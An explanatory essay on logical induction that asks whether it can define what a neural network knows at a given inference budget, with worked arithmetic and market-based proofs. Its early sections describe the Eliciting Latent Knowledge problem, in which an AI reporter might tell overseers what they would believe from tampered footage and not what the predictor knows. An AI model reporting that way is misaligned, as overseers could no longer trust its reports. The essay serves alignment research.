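# Logical induction as a model of what a neural network knows at each inference budget

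## Knowing a fact and being able to work it out

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can hold sensible beliefs about mathematical claims before it has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that gives every sentence of a formal language a credence, or degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The algorithm revises these credences day by day so that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it at limited risk.

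Neural networks show something similar. A language model may get a sum wrong when it has to answer at once but right when it can write out its working, although nobody has told it anything new. Perhaps a network has a definite state of knowledge at each inference budget, as a logical inductor has a definite state of belief on each day, and perhaps the theory of logical inductors also applies to networks. Some AI safety researchers want a definition of this state of knowledge because they hope to find out what a network knows but does not report.

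### A theft that the camera does not show

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe that problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with sensors and actuators too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's central component is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. People judge which forecasts look good, and another model learns to copy their judgments. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast gets a high score from that model.

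Many of these sequences are too intricate for a person to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the picture. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can still produce a picture that looks fine. Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are worth having, and that enough of them might happen to work. But they don't want to rely on cameras, because they want a method that holds in the worst case and would dislike an arms race between the owner's sensors and the owner's security system.

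"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor what it knows. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has tampered with the camera. The paper argues that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, since the footage no longer depends on what is in the room. It therefore adds a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can train the reporter only on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, and they have to hope that it stays honest on harder ones. It may not, because a reporter that works out what a person watching the footage would believe does just as well in training as one that translates the predictor's own view. When ARC announced the work, it described the core difficulty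 as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Christiano and colleagues put "know" in quotation marks, and much of their argument doesn't need a more precise definition. Their main test case assumes a predictor that reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables in which some depend on others. It fixes the variables it has observed, computes a joint probability distribution over the rest, and derives its forecast from that distribution. If the forecast depends on a robber's tampering, the tampering has to appear somewhere in the distribution, so the reporter has something definite to report.

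Real networks are messier, as they acknowledge. A network might compute what every pixel will show without inferring that the diamond has gone. That inference could be short or very long. If the reporter then answers "unknown", it may be withholding what the predictor knew, or it may be accurately describing a predictor that had not made the inference. Judging the reporter's honesty therefore requires a rule for what the predictor knew. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider predictors that reason by logical deduction, and they expect each deduction to behave much like an update in an approximate inference algorithm. That seems plausible, but the algorithm's state changes with every update, so someone still has to choose which state counts as its knowledge.

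### One product, three claims

Arithmetic raises the same difficulty. The product 4,837 × 6,291 is 30,429,567. It ends in 7, exceeds 30 million, and has 9 as its thousands digit. All three facts follow from rules that schoolchildren learn, but some take more work to derive than others.

Finding the last digit takes one small multiplication, 7 × 1. Checking the second claim takes a good choice of round numbers. 4,800 × 6,250 is exactly 30 million, and both of those factors are too small, so the true product must be larger. The more obvious choice, 5,000 × 6,000, also gives 30 million, but it can't confirm the claim because it rounds one factor up and the other down. Finding the thousands digit takes most of the long multiplication. The partial products are 4,837, 435,330, 967,400 and 29,022,000. Adding the columns from the right gives 7, then 6, then 15 (write 5, carry 1), then 4 + 5 + 7 +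 2 + 1 = 19, so the thousands digit is 9. There are ways to save a few steps, but the answer depends on every digit of both factors, even the first digit of each.

No reasoner that has to compute its conclusions is logically omniscient, which is the philosophers' term for already believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. If a network were logically omniscient, learning to multiply would be enough for it to know all three claims, along with the prime factors of every whole number, however large. If it had learned a definition of π, it would also know the 10^100th digit, which *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives as an example of a question that nobody has the computing power to settle. Assuming logical omniscience would also ruin the SmartVault project. A predictor that had learned enough physics would count as knowing every consequence of the scene in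 front of it, so an honest reporter would fail the test whenever the predictor had not worked one of them out.

We could instead say that the network knows whatever it answers correctly. People can check this, but the answers change with the time allowed. If a network has to name the thousands digit at once, it may only be able to guess, and one guess in ten will be right by luck. Given room to work, the same network, with the same weights, may get 9 every time. The definition then implies both that the network knows the digit and that it doesn't, with no reason to prefer either conclusion. It also doesn't cover the SmartVault predictor, the case that first raised the problem, because that predictor outputs footage and never answers questions about the diamond.

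### What a model can spend on a question

For a language model, "the time allowed" has a fairly exact meaning. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. One run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability distribution over the next token. Each layer does a lot of arithmetic in parallel, but most models have a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. This limit is the same whether the question is about the last digit of a product or the thousands digit.

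A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. It picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text, so later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. A chain of thought is text that a model writes as working before it answers. For the multiplication, it could contain the four partial products and then the column sums, so no single pass would have to do more than a small part of the work. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar setup, a predictor with a "cognitive scratchspace", which could be pen and paper. They noted that latent knowledge could then arise in the algorithm that runs on the scratchspace, as well as in the model that chose the algorithm.

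The inference budget is the amount of computation a trained model may use to answer a question. We can measure it in layers (by examining the model's state at an intermediate layer), reasoning tokens, or samples (separate attempts at the same question). The budget can vary between questions while the weights stay fixed.

At a small budget, a model might have a credence of, say, 0.99 that the product ends in 7, 0.7 that it exceeds 30 million, and 0.1 in each possible thousands digit. With more budget, its credences in the first two claims and in the correct thousands digit should rise towards 1. The standard theory of rational credence doesn't allow anyone who is certain of the rules of arithmetic to hold any of those three initial credences, which is a problem for treating a table of the credences at each budget as what the model knows.

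### Why probability theory leaves no room for doubt about arithmetic

The standard theory is ordinary probability theory, applied to sentences. Yuan sets out what it requires of a coherent set of credences. A logical truth gets probability 1. Equivalent sentences get equal probabilities. And for any two sentences A and B,

P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A).

Suppose that A implies B. Then A is equivalent to "B and A", so these two sentences have the same probability. The last term of the equation cannot be negative, so P(B) is at least P(B and A), and therefore at least P(A).

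This rule makes sense for claims about the world, since nobody should think it likelier that a burglar came in through the window than that a burglar came in at all. In arithmetic it has an odd result. Let A be the few axioms that govern addition and multiplication, and let B be the claim that the thousands digit of 4,837 × 6,291 is 9. A implies B, as long multiplication shows, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must be certain of the 9 before doing any multiplication. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian, who obeys the probability rules exactly, must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

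Probability theory also has no way to represent learning by thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a person who knows what program a computer is running but does not know its output. The input may depend on an unseen coin toss, in which case no amount of thought will help and the person has to look at the coin. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and the person has not yet worked it out. This second kind of uncertainty, which more thinking alone could settle, is called logical uncertainty. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can be used when the person sees the coin, but it cannot represent working out the digit. As Yuan explains, coherent credences change only on learning a statement that did not already have probability 1, and every provable statement had probability 1 from the start.

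Some philosophers accept all this and treat logical omniscience as part of ideal rationality, which real reasoners fall short of. That position is consistent, but it gives little help in distinguishing reasonable uncertainty from unreasonable uncertainty. Before anyone does the calculation, a credence of 0.1 that the thousands digit is 9 seems sensible and a credence of 0.9 that it is 4 seems silly, yet both fall short of the ideal. In a subtler example from Yuan, if nobody has tested a large number N for divisors, a reasonable credence that it is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for numbers near 10^100. This is a good estimate even though each such number is either prime or not.

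Garrabrant and colleagues trace this difficulty back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who recognised in 1950 that coherent probabilities require logical omniscience and proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person betting on a remote digit of π, who must compute the digit to comply with probability theory, even if computing it costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem was entirely general and concerned logical consequence itself. He proposed that an implication should constrain people's credences only once they know it holds, so they can reasonably be unsure of the thousands digit before doing the multiplication.

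Hacking's remedy permits doubt but doesn't specify how much. Before the digit is proved, 0.1 for the 9 and 0.9 for the 4 are both allowed, and Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open the hard part, how to assign probabilities in the meantime. They drew on the betting arguments that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used to defend the probability rules. According to these arguments, anyone who breaks the rules will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose, known as a Dutch book. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that this sets an implausibly high standard, since the bookmaker need only know one logical fact that the other party does not. If someone sells for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the thousands digit is 9, a buyer who has done the multiplication makes a sure 90 cents. The seller loses because they haven't done the arithmetic, which doesn't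 make them irrational. Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker test, and Garrabrant and colleagues built theirs by limiting the bettors' computing power.

Garrabrant and colleagues observe that most people know that "1+1 is even" and "1+1+1+1 is even" are true, but have to stop and count when the string of ones is much longer, although they need no new rule to do it. To separate "what a reasoner already knows from what they could infer" with further computing, they require the reasoner to write its credences down explicitly. They picture a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. On day n the reasoner fills in column n, building on the earlier columns and, in their algorithm, using more computing power than the day before. Its beliefs on that day are the entries in that column. If another minute of counting would establish a claim, that has no effect on the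 reasoner's beliefs until the count has changed an entry.

A trained network has weights but no such spreadsheet, so someone would have to build one, with a column for each inference budget. The user can raise that budget from a single forward pass to many thousands of tokens of reasoning. The question is whether credences indexed this way would give a principled definition of what the network knows after a given amount of inference, or only a record of what it happened to answer.

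## How a logical inductor sets its probabilities

Garrabrant and colleagues test a reasoner's credences by treating each one as a price at which others can bet against the reasoner. They then construct an algorithm that passes this test.

### Prices, proofs and worlds

In the theory, the spreadsheet is a market, which is a computable sequence of price lists P_1, P_2, P_3, ..., one for each day. P_n(A) is the price on day n of a share in sentence A, which is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. If the reasoner's credence on day 12 that 4,837 × 6,291 has 9 as its thousands digit is 0.1, anyone can buy a share in that claim from the reasoner, or sell one to it, for 10 cents that day. The algorithm gives a non-zero price to only finitely many sentences on each list, so that the reasoner can finish writing it. A price of zero may therefore mean only that the sentence has not come up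 yet.

Proofs come from a separate source called the deductive process, a computable list of proved sentences that is finite on every day and can grow but never shrink. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. If a full formal proof of the thousands digit takes 5,000 characters, the reasoner has to assign the claim a probability for 4,999 days before the list settles it.

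To value a bet on a sentence that has not yet been proved or disproved, the theory uses worlds. A world labels every sentence true or false, and the labels may contradict each other. A world is propositionally consistent if its labels respect the words "and", "or" and "not". For example, if A is true in such a world, then "not A" is false and "A or B" is true. The labels need not respect arithmetic, so "the thousands digit is 9" and "the thousands digit is 4" can both be true in a propositionally consistent world, because propositional logic treats them as unrelated sentences. The plausible worlds on day n are the propositionally consistent ones in which every sentence proved so far is true. A world with both digits therefore remains plausible until the deductive process lists something that excludes it, such as "the thousands digit is not both 9 and 4".

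A computer can apply this standard, though it may seem lax. A truth table is enough to check "and", "or" and "not" across a finite set of sentences, whereas no algorithm can decide in general whether a world agrees with everything the axioms of arithmetic imply. The logical inductor doesn't need access to the sentences' meanings. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its input as a series of facts about numbered items, for instance that number 92305 or number 19666 is true.

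### Traders

A trader is a sequence of betting strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n names finitely many sentences and gives a formula for each. The formula takes the prices up to and including that day's and returns the number of shares to buy, with a negative number for a sale. The trader pays or receives the current price. Buying 3 shares of A at 40 cents and selling 2 shares of B at 30 cents costs 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.60 dollars, which leaves the trader holding

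−0.60 + 3A − 2B.

At the day's own prices every order is worth exactly zero, so a trader can profit only where the prices are wrong.

A trader can find such errors without any view on which sentences are true. One strategy in the paper compares the prices of A and "not not A", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades of each equals the price difference in dollars. If A costs 10 cents and "not not A" costs 15, it buys 0.05 of a share of A and sells 0.05 of a share of "not not A". The two holdings cancel in every propositionally consistent world, so the trader keeps 0.05 × 5 cents, or a quarter of a cent, at no risk. A trader can correct this one kind of inconsistency and ignore everything else. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as a key difference from earlier methods of pooling expert advice, in which each expert has to predict the world.

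The theory covers only efficiently computable traders. Such a trader must produce its strategy for day n within a number of steps given by some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ + 100. Its work can grow from day to day, but not exponentially.

### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus its shares, each valued at $1 if the sentence is true in that world and at nothing otherwise. There is one such figure for every plausible world on every day. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these figures is bounded below but not above. In symbols, if T_i is the order on day i and W(…) is the value of a holding in world W, the set is

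{ W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n) : n is any day and W is any world plausible on day n }.

A trader can exploit a market that prices the 9 at 10 cents forever by buying one share a day. Just before the proof appears on day 5,000, the trader has spent about $500, all of which it has lost in any world where the digit is not 9. Once the proof is on the list, the digit is 9 in every plausible world. The trader's 5,000 shares are then worth $5,000, a gain of $4,500, and each further purchase adds 90 cents. This counts as exploitation because the trader's plausible losses never exceed about $500, while its gains grow without limit.

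A reasoner can lose money to a single Dutch book, such as the sale of the 10-cent ticket, without being exploitable. A market can misprice the digit for years and still pass the test, provided that it eventually stops. The test applies to the whole sequence of columns, and no single column can fail it, so it is of limited use for judging a reasoner's credences at a particular stage.

Traders can also profit from sentences that the deductive process never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two sentences, A and B, where the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. In the simplest case, A is a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, and B is its negation. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, spending a total of $5.

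| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $20 | +$15 |
| Only A true | $10 | +$5 |
| Only B true | $10 | +$5 |
| Neither true | $0 | −$5 |

When "A or B" joins the list of proved sentences, the world in the last row is no longer plausible, and the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world. If the market keeps offering the same prices, the trader can repeat the purchase every day and gain without limit, even though no share ever pays out. The market can prevent this only by raising the two prices until they add up to a dollar, or very nearly.

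*Market Logic I*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, objects that the theory assumes classical logic and so cannot provide evidence for it. The worlds follow the classical rules for "and", "or" and "not" by definition, and traders can bet on any combination of sentences. According to the essay, an earlier draft of the theory got the same result from explicit exchange rules. A trader could swap one share in a sentence and one share in its negation for a dollar. At prices of 50 and 45 cents the pair costs 95 cents, so traders would keep buying pairs until the two prices added up to a dollar. Sam Eisenstat has devised a version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that either a sentence or its negation must hold, and there the two prices need not add up to a dollar. The objection seems right, because the theory explains how a reasoner with limited computing power can come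 to follow classical logic but gives no independent reason for doing so. For claims about a single product the choice of logic hardly matters, because anything a finite calculation settles holds in both.

A market is a logical inductor if it satisfies the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, relative to a deductive process. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) present the criterion as a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. It is weaker because it limits the bettors' computing power and counts only unlimited winnings. They prove that for every deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion. Their other results about logical inductors, such as the coherence of their credences in the limit, follow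 from the criterion alone.

### Why orders must vary continuously with prices

The algorithm has to choose prices before anyone trades, but whether those prices are good depends on how traders would respond to them. This circularity can leave no acceptable price. For example, a language that can describe the market's own algorithm can express a sentence C that says "the price of C today is below 50 cents". A share of C is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents, because C is then true, and nothing otherwise. A trader that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one share at 50 cents or above therefore makes at least 50 cents whatever the price is. With a new sentence of this kind every day, it would exploit any market.

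Garrabrant and colleagues rule this trader out by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader can build its formulas only from prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and a restricted form of division, 1/max(1, x). None of these operations can make an order jump. The trader can still approximate its original rule, for example by buying one share at 49 cents or less, selling one at 51 cents or more, and changing its order steadily in between, but its order is then zero at 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the requirement as a limit on precision, meaning that traders can see prices but cannot react to arbitrarily small differences in them.

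They think that something like continuity is unavoidable for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself, but it can take a slightly looser form. In *Market Logic I*, a strategy can return a range of orders at a given price. This lets a trader buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price above it, as long as it accepts every order between those two when the price is exactly 50 cents.

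### Finding prices that one trader cannot beat

The algorithm has three subroutines, which Garrabrant and colleagues call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. MarketMaker deals with a single trader whose formulas it has been given. It needs prices at which the day's order gains almost nothing, whichever sentences are true. The proof that such prices exist uses an adjustment rule, applied to every sentence in the order:

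new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered)).

Adding dollars to shares makes no economic sense, but the rule raises a price when the trader buys, lowers it when the trader sells, and keeps every price between 0 and 1. The rule is also continuous, because the orders are. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule that turns each list of n numbers between 0 and 1 into another such list leaves at least one list unchanged. At the prices on that list, the trader can be buying a sentence only if its price is already $1, since otherwise the rule would raise the price, and can be selling only if the price is already zero. Buying at $1 or selling for nothing never makes a profit, so the order gains nothing in any world.

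For example, if a trader always estimates a sentence's probability at 0.8 and orders 0.8 − p shares when the price is p, the rule turns every price into p + (0.8 − p) = 0.8. That is the fixed point, so the market's credence matches the trader's estimate.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a suitable list of prices exists but gives no way to find it, and some of the prices may be irrational. MarketMaker therefore tries lists of fractions one at a time. It checks each list against every way of labelling the relevant sentences true or false, and stops at the first one that limits the trader's gain on day n to at most 2^(-n) dollars in every case. The search always succeeds because the gain varies continuously with the prices, so some list of fractions close to the fixed point meets this limit. Over all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

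### Combining every trader into one

A logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders. MarketMaker could handle them if the algorithm could merge them into a single trader. Adding up their orders doesn't work, because a bad trader's unlimited losses could offset a good trader's unlimited gains. MarketMaker might then limit their combined profit while the good trader kept making money.

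Budgeter prevents this by capping each trader's losses at a budget of b dollars. If the trader's orders would have lost b dollars or more by some earlier day, in a world that was plausible on that day, Budgeter cancels all its later orders. Otherwise it works out how much money the trader has left in each plausible world and shrinks the new order just enough to prevent overspending in any of them. Suppose the budget is $10, the trader is down $7 in one plausible world, and its new order could lose another $6 there. Only $3 is left, so Budgeter halves the order, or cuts it further if half the order would still overspend in another plausible world. Budgeter doesn't change the orders of a trader that never gets near its budget.

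The deductive process affects prices through Budgeter, which considers only plausible worlds. MarketMaker doesn't use the list of proved sentences, because it guards against every labelling, even those that proofs have ruled out. If a trader with a budget of $1 has spent 90 cents on nine shares in the digit 9, it has 10 cents left to bet with while some other digit remains plausible. Once the process proves that the digit is 9, the shares are worth $9 in every plausible world, and the trader has $9.10. If it had bought shares in the digit 4 instead, it would have lost the 90 cents once the process ruled that digit out. A proof changes later credences by changing which traders can afford to bet, although a trader can also run the deductive process itself as far as its computing time allows.

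TradingFirm then combines the traders. To list them, it goes through all pairs of a computer program and a polynomial. On day n it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, that trader places no order. Every entry on the list is therefore an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears somewhere. Trader number k begins on day k. TradingFirm makes a copy of it for each whole-number budget b and gives that copy a weight of 2^(-k-b):

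firm's order = the sum, over all k and b, of 2^(-k-b) × (trader k's order, capped by budget b).

The weights add up to 1. Since a copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, the whole firm can lose at most $2. TradingFirm can compute the infinite sum in finite time because only n traders are active on day n, and increasing their budgets beyond a certain size doesn't change their orders. MarketMaker then finds prices at which the firm's order gains at most 2^(-n) dollars, and uses them as the day's credences.

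In a simple case, only traders 1 and 2 are active, both have fixed opinions about the same sentence, and neither is short of money. Trader 1 orders 0.1 − p shares and trader 2 orders 0.9 − p. Their weights, summed over all budgets, are 1/2 and 1/4. The firm's order is zero when 0.5 × (0.1 − p) + 0.25 × (0.9 − p) = 0, which gives a price of about 37 cents. This price is an average of the two opinions, weighted towards the trader listed first.

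### Why no efficient trader can win

Suppose some efficient trader exploited these prices. It would be number k on the list, and missing the days before day k would cost it only a finite amount. Because its losses are bounded, some whole-number budget b would never restrict it, so the copy with that budget would also win without limit. TradingFirm includes a fixed fraction of that copy, 2^(-k-b), and its other holdings can lose at most $2 in total, so the firm would win without limit too. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain at or below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

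The same argument limits how much a trader can win, but the limit can be very high. If the copy of trader k with budget b wins G dollars, then 2^(-k-b) × G − 2 can be at most 1, so G is at most 3 × 2^(k+b). For trader number 10 with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. For trader number 100 with the same budget, it is about 10^32 dollars. If only traders far down the list can detect some pattern, the prices may keep violating it for a very long time. The theory doesn't specify the order of the list, so it doesn't determine which patterns only those traders can detect.

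### Unguided and slow

The order of traders on the list also affects which sentences receive a credence. Each day, MarketMaker prices only the sentences in the firm's order. Someone who wants to know the thousands digit of 4,837 × 6,291 cannot direct the algorithm to it and has to wait until a trader on the list bets on it. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm does nothing like "thinking about what to think about". They speculate that a separate program could decide how to allocate computing time, and could use a logical inductor to estimate which mathematical facts are likely to be relevant.

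The algorithm also wastes a lot of computation. If the firm's order covers 30 sentences, there are 2^30 (over a billion) ways to label them true or false, and MarketMaker may have to check each candidate price list against all of them. The required precision doubles every day, while the list of traders keeps growing and presumably consists mostly of useless programs. Garrabrant and colleagues admit to "abysmal runtime". They compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but the idea of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will be useful in a similar way.

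Running every trader on the list and then searching for prices takes far more computation than any one of those traders uses. The construction therefore guarantees protection only against traders with much less computing power than the reasoner has. Anyone who applies the criterion to another kind of reasoner has to decide which traders should be unable to exploit it.

Garrabrant and colleagues limited traders to polynomial time because it is mathematically convenient, but they wrote in 2017 that this choice is "not crucial to the definition". A limit of about n² steps would produce a "dumber" inductor that runs faster. The same construction works with traders limited to linear time, although the market would lose some of its guarantees. The sentences can also describe things outside mathematics, such as the bits of a webcam image, which the inductor would then learn to predict. In 2016,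 Garrabrant and colleagues also proposed a practical experiment that would take a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, and find approximately stable prices by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. They left open whether the result would be good at learning logical patterns.

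## What logical inductors are guaranteed to learn, and how soon

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) explain why many other properties follow from that one condition. Suppose an efficient method can detect some pattern among logical claims. If prices kept failing to reflect the pattern, a trader could use the method to make unlimited money. The condition rules out such a trader, so prices must eventually reflect the pattern. The argument doesn't establish when this happens.

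### Credences that settle

The credence in any single sentence converges to a fixed value. If the credence that the thousands digit of 4,837 × 6,291 is 9 instead kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share for less than 40 cents and sell it for more than 60. Each round would earn at least 20 cents, whether or not the digit is 9.

Garrabrant and colleagues fix two faults in this plan. First, traders' orders must vary continuously with prices, so the trader in the proof buys gradually as the price falls from 45 cents to 40 and sells gradually as it rises from 55 to 60. Second, the definition of exploitation requires limited losses, so the trader never holds more than one share. If it bought 10 shares before one rise, 100 before the next and 1,000 before the one after that, it would profit on every batch while risking ever larger sums.

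Convergence promises nothing about a particular day. It allows only finitely many swings between 0.4 and 0.6, but they can be any distance apart.

The values that credences settle on also obey probability theory, a property called limit coherence. Credence in a theorem tends to 1, and credence in a refutable sentence tends to 0. If two sentences cannot both be true, the credence that at least one of them is true tends to the sum of their separate credences. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that these three conditions are enough to define a probability distribution over all consistent worlds. The trader that enforces the first condition waits for a proof and then buys a share every day, so it would gain without limit if the price of the 9 settled at 95 cents.

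A reasoner can easily get theorems right in the limit. It could give every sentence a credence of 0, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence's credence to 1 when it finds a proof of that sentence. A logical inductor often gives a theorem high credence before it has a proof, which this simple reasoner would never do.

### Getting ahead of the proofs

Suppose a program can list theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … without end, producing the nth in time polynomial in n. Then P_n(φ_n), the credence in the nth theorem on day n, tends to 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction. In their example, a slow computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. The nth sentence states that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Each sentence can be proved by running the program on that input, which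 may take an astronomical number of steps even though writing the sentence down takes very few.

The trader behind this result uses a fixed margin, say 5 cents. When the price of φ_n on day n is below 95 cents, it buys a share, waits until the deductive process has proved φ_n, and then looks for another theorem to buy. Each round risks less than a dollar and earns at least 5 cents. If the price of φ_n on day n were below 95 cents for infinitely many n, the trader would complete infinitely many rounds and exploit the market.

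Garrabrant and colleagues compare the list to the conjectures of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs, and the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who checked them. Once Hardy had verified enough of the early conjectures, he could reasonably trust later ones that he was still far from being able to prove.

They describe this as learning "in a timely manner", a phrase to which they give an exact meaning. Let p_1, p_2, p_3 and so on be fractions between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can also write out. A market assigns these values to the sentences in a timely manner if, for every margin ε above zero, there is a day N such that

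|P_n(φ_n) − p_n| < ε for every n greater than N.

In the spreadsheet of credences, this condition applies to the diagonal, which holds the credence in sentence 1 on day 1, sentence 2 on day 2, and so on. The guarantee also extends beyond this diagonal. A program that can list the theorems efficiently can also list just those numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and provability induction applies to the shorter list too. The credence on day n in theorem n² (theorem 10,000 on day 100, for example) therefore also tends to 1.

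"Timely" learning can still take a long time, because the definition puts no limit on N. Long proofs don't prevent the credences from reaching 1, but they may delay it. Suppose the proof of the nth theorem arrives on day 2^n. A trader that bets on one theorem at a time and buys the 10th on day 10 isn't paid until day 1,024. If it then buys the 1,024th, it isn't paid until day 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that they designed these traders to make their own proofs easy and that a cleverer trader would profit faster, but they don't calculate how much faster.

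### Rises that prices cannot put off

Provability induction covers lists made up entirely of theorems, and lists made up entirely of refutable sentences, for which the credences tend to 0. Another result, preemptive learning, applies to any list that an efficient program can write out. In symbols,

lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (the highest value of P_m(φ_n) on any day m from n onwards),

where the limit inferior is, roughly, the highest level that a sequence doesn't keep dropping clearly below. Suppose that every sentence far enough down the list will at some point reach a credence of at least 0.7, perhaps only for a while. Then the credences on day n cannot keep falling short of 0.7 by any fixed margin. The corresponding result holds for falls.

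The trader here buys shares in a sentence when they are cheap and sells them after the price rises, so it needs no proof of the sentence. But it can run short of cash while it waits. Suppose it spends $1 every day, and the shares it buys on day n take until day 4n to double in price. By day 100 it has spent $100 and sold only the first 25 days' purchases, for $50. In a world where its unsold shares are worthless, it is down $50, and this deficit keeps growing even though every investment eventually doubles.

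Garrabrant and colleagues solve this with a lemma about guaranteed returns. If an efficient method supplies an endless series of trades, each certain to gain at least some fixed fraction of the number of shares traded, then the size of those trades must shrink to zero in a logical inductor's market. The proof combines the trades into a single trader that tracks which bets have paid off and scales down each new bet so that its open bets never total more than one share. The trader's possible losses stay below a fixed limit, and its profits would grow forever if the trades didn't shrink.

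The same lemma implies persistence of knowledge. Suppose an efficient program computes numbers p_n, and the gap between p_n and P_∞(φ_n), the value on which the credence in φ_n settles, tends to zero. Then the largest gap between p_n and the credence in φ_n on any day from n onwards also tends to zero. For example, when n is large enough, the credence that the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n cannot be close to 1 on day n, drop to 0.3 for a long time, and then recover. Again, the result gives no figure for how large n must be.

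### Digits that nobody can predict

Some lists have no pattern that an efficient trader can find. For example, let the nth sentence be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, with the digit's position given by the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Each sentence is easy to write down, and a finite calculation would settle it, but nobody could finish that calculation by day n. If no efficient method can predict these digits better than chance, the credence in the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.1.

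Garrabrant and colleagues call a list of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences tends to p in every infinite selection made by an efficient rule. The rules can use the market's own prices and can give sentences fractional weights. Under this definition, randomness is relative to computing power. For example, the digits of π are fixed, and they look random only to someone who cannot calculate them in time.

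If the price of a 7 kept dropping to 8 cents, a trader could buy at that price, and about one share in ten would pay $1, for an average gain of 2 cents a share. The proportion of 7s among the digits it buys must also tend to one in ten, because its purchases are themselves an efficient selection based on prices. As before, the trader limits its open bets to one share in total. Provability induction is the special case in which the frequency is 1.

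Unlike Hacking's proposal, this result gives a reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9 as a credence in an uncalculated digit. It applies only to calculations that the traders can't carry out, so it doesn't cover long multiplication, because a program can multiply two n-digit numbers in time polynomial in n. Suppose the nth item on a list concerns the middle digit of the product of two n-digit numbers. An efficient program can work out the digit and write down the correct claim, so the correct claims form an efficient list of theorems. By provability induction, the credence in the right digit on day n tends to 1 as n grows.

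Other theorems relate credences to how often the sentences are true. The list must again come from an efficient program, and the axioms must prove or disprove every sentence on it. Recurring calibration concerns the days on which the credence in that day's sentence lies in some range, say from 0.75 to 0.85. If there are infinitely many such days and the proportion of true sentences among them converges, its limit lies in that range. If the proportion doesn't converge, it keeps returning to the range or arbitrarily close to it.

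A good reasoner can look badly calibrated in the meantime. In an example from the paper, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own digit of π, too far out for the reasoner to compute, and the sentences in the block are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A credence of 0.5 is right for every sentence. But if the block of 1,000 is true and the block of 10,000 is false, at least 90% of all the sentences so far are true after the block of 1,000, and at most 10% are true after the block of 10,000.

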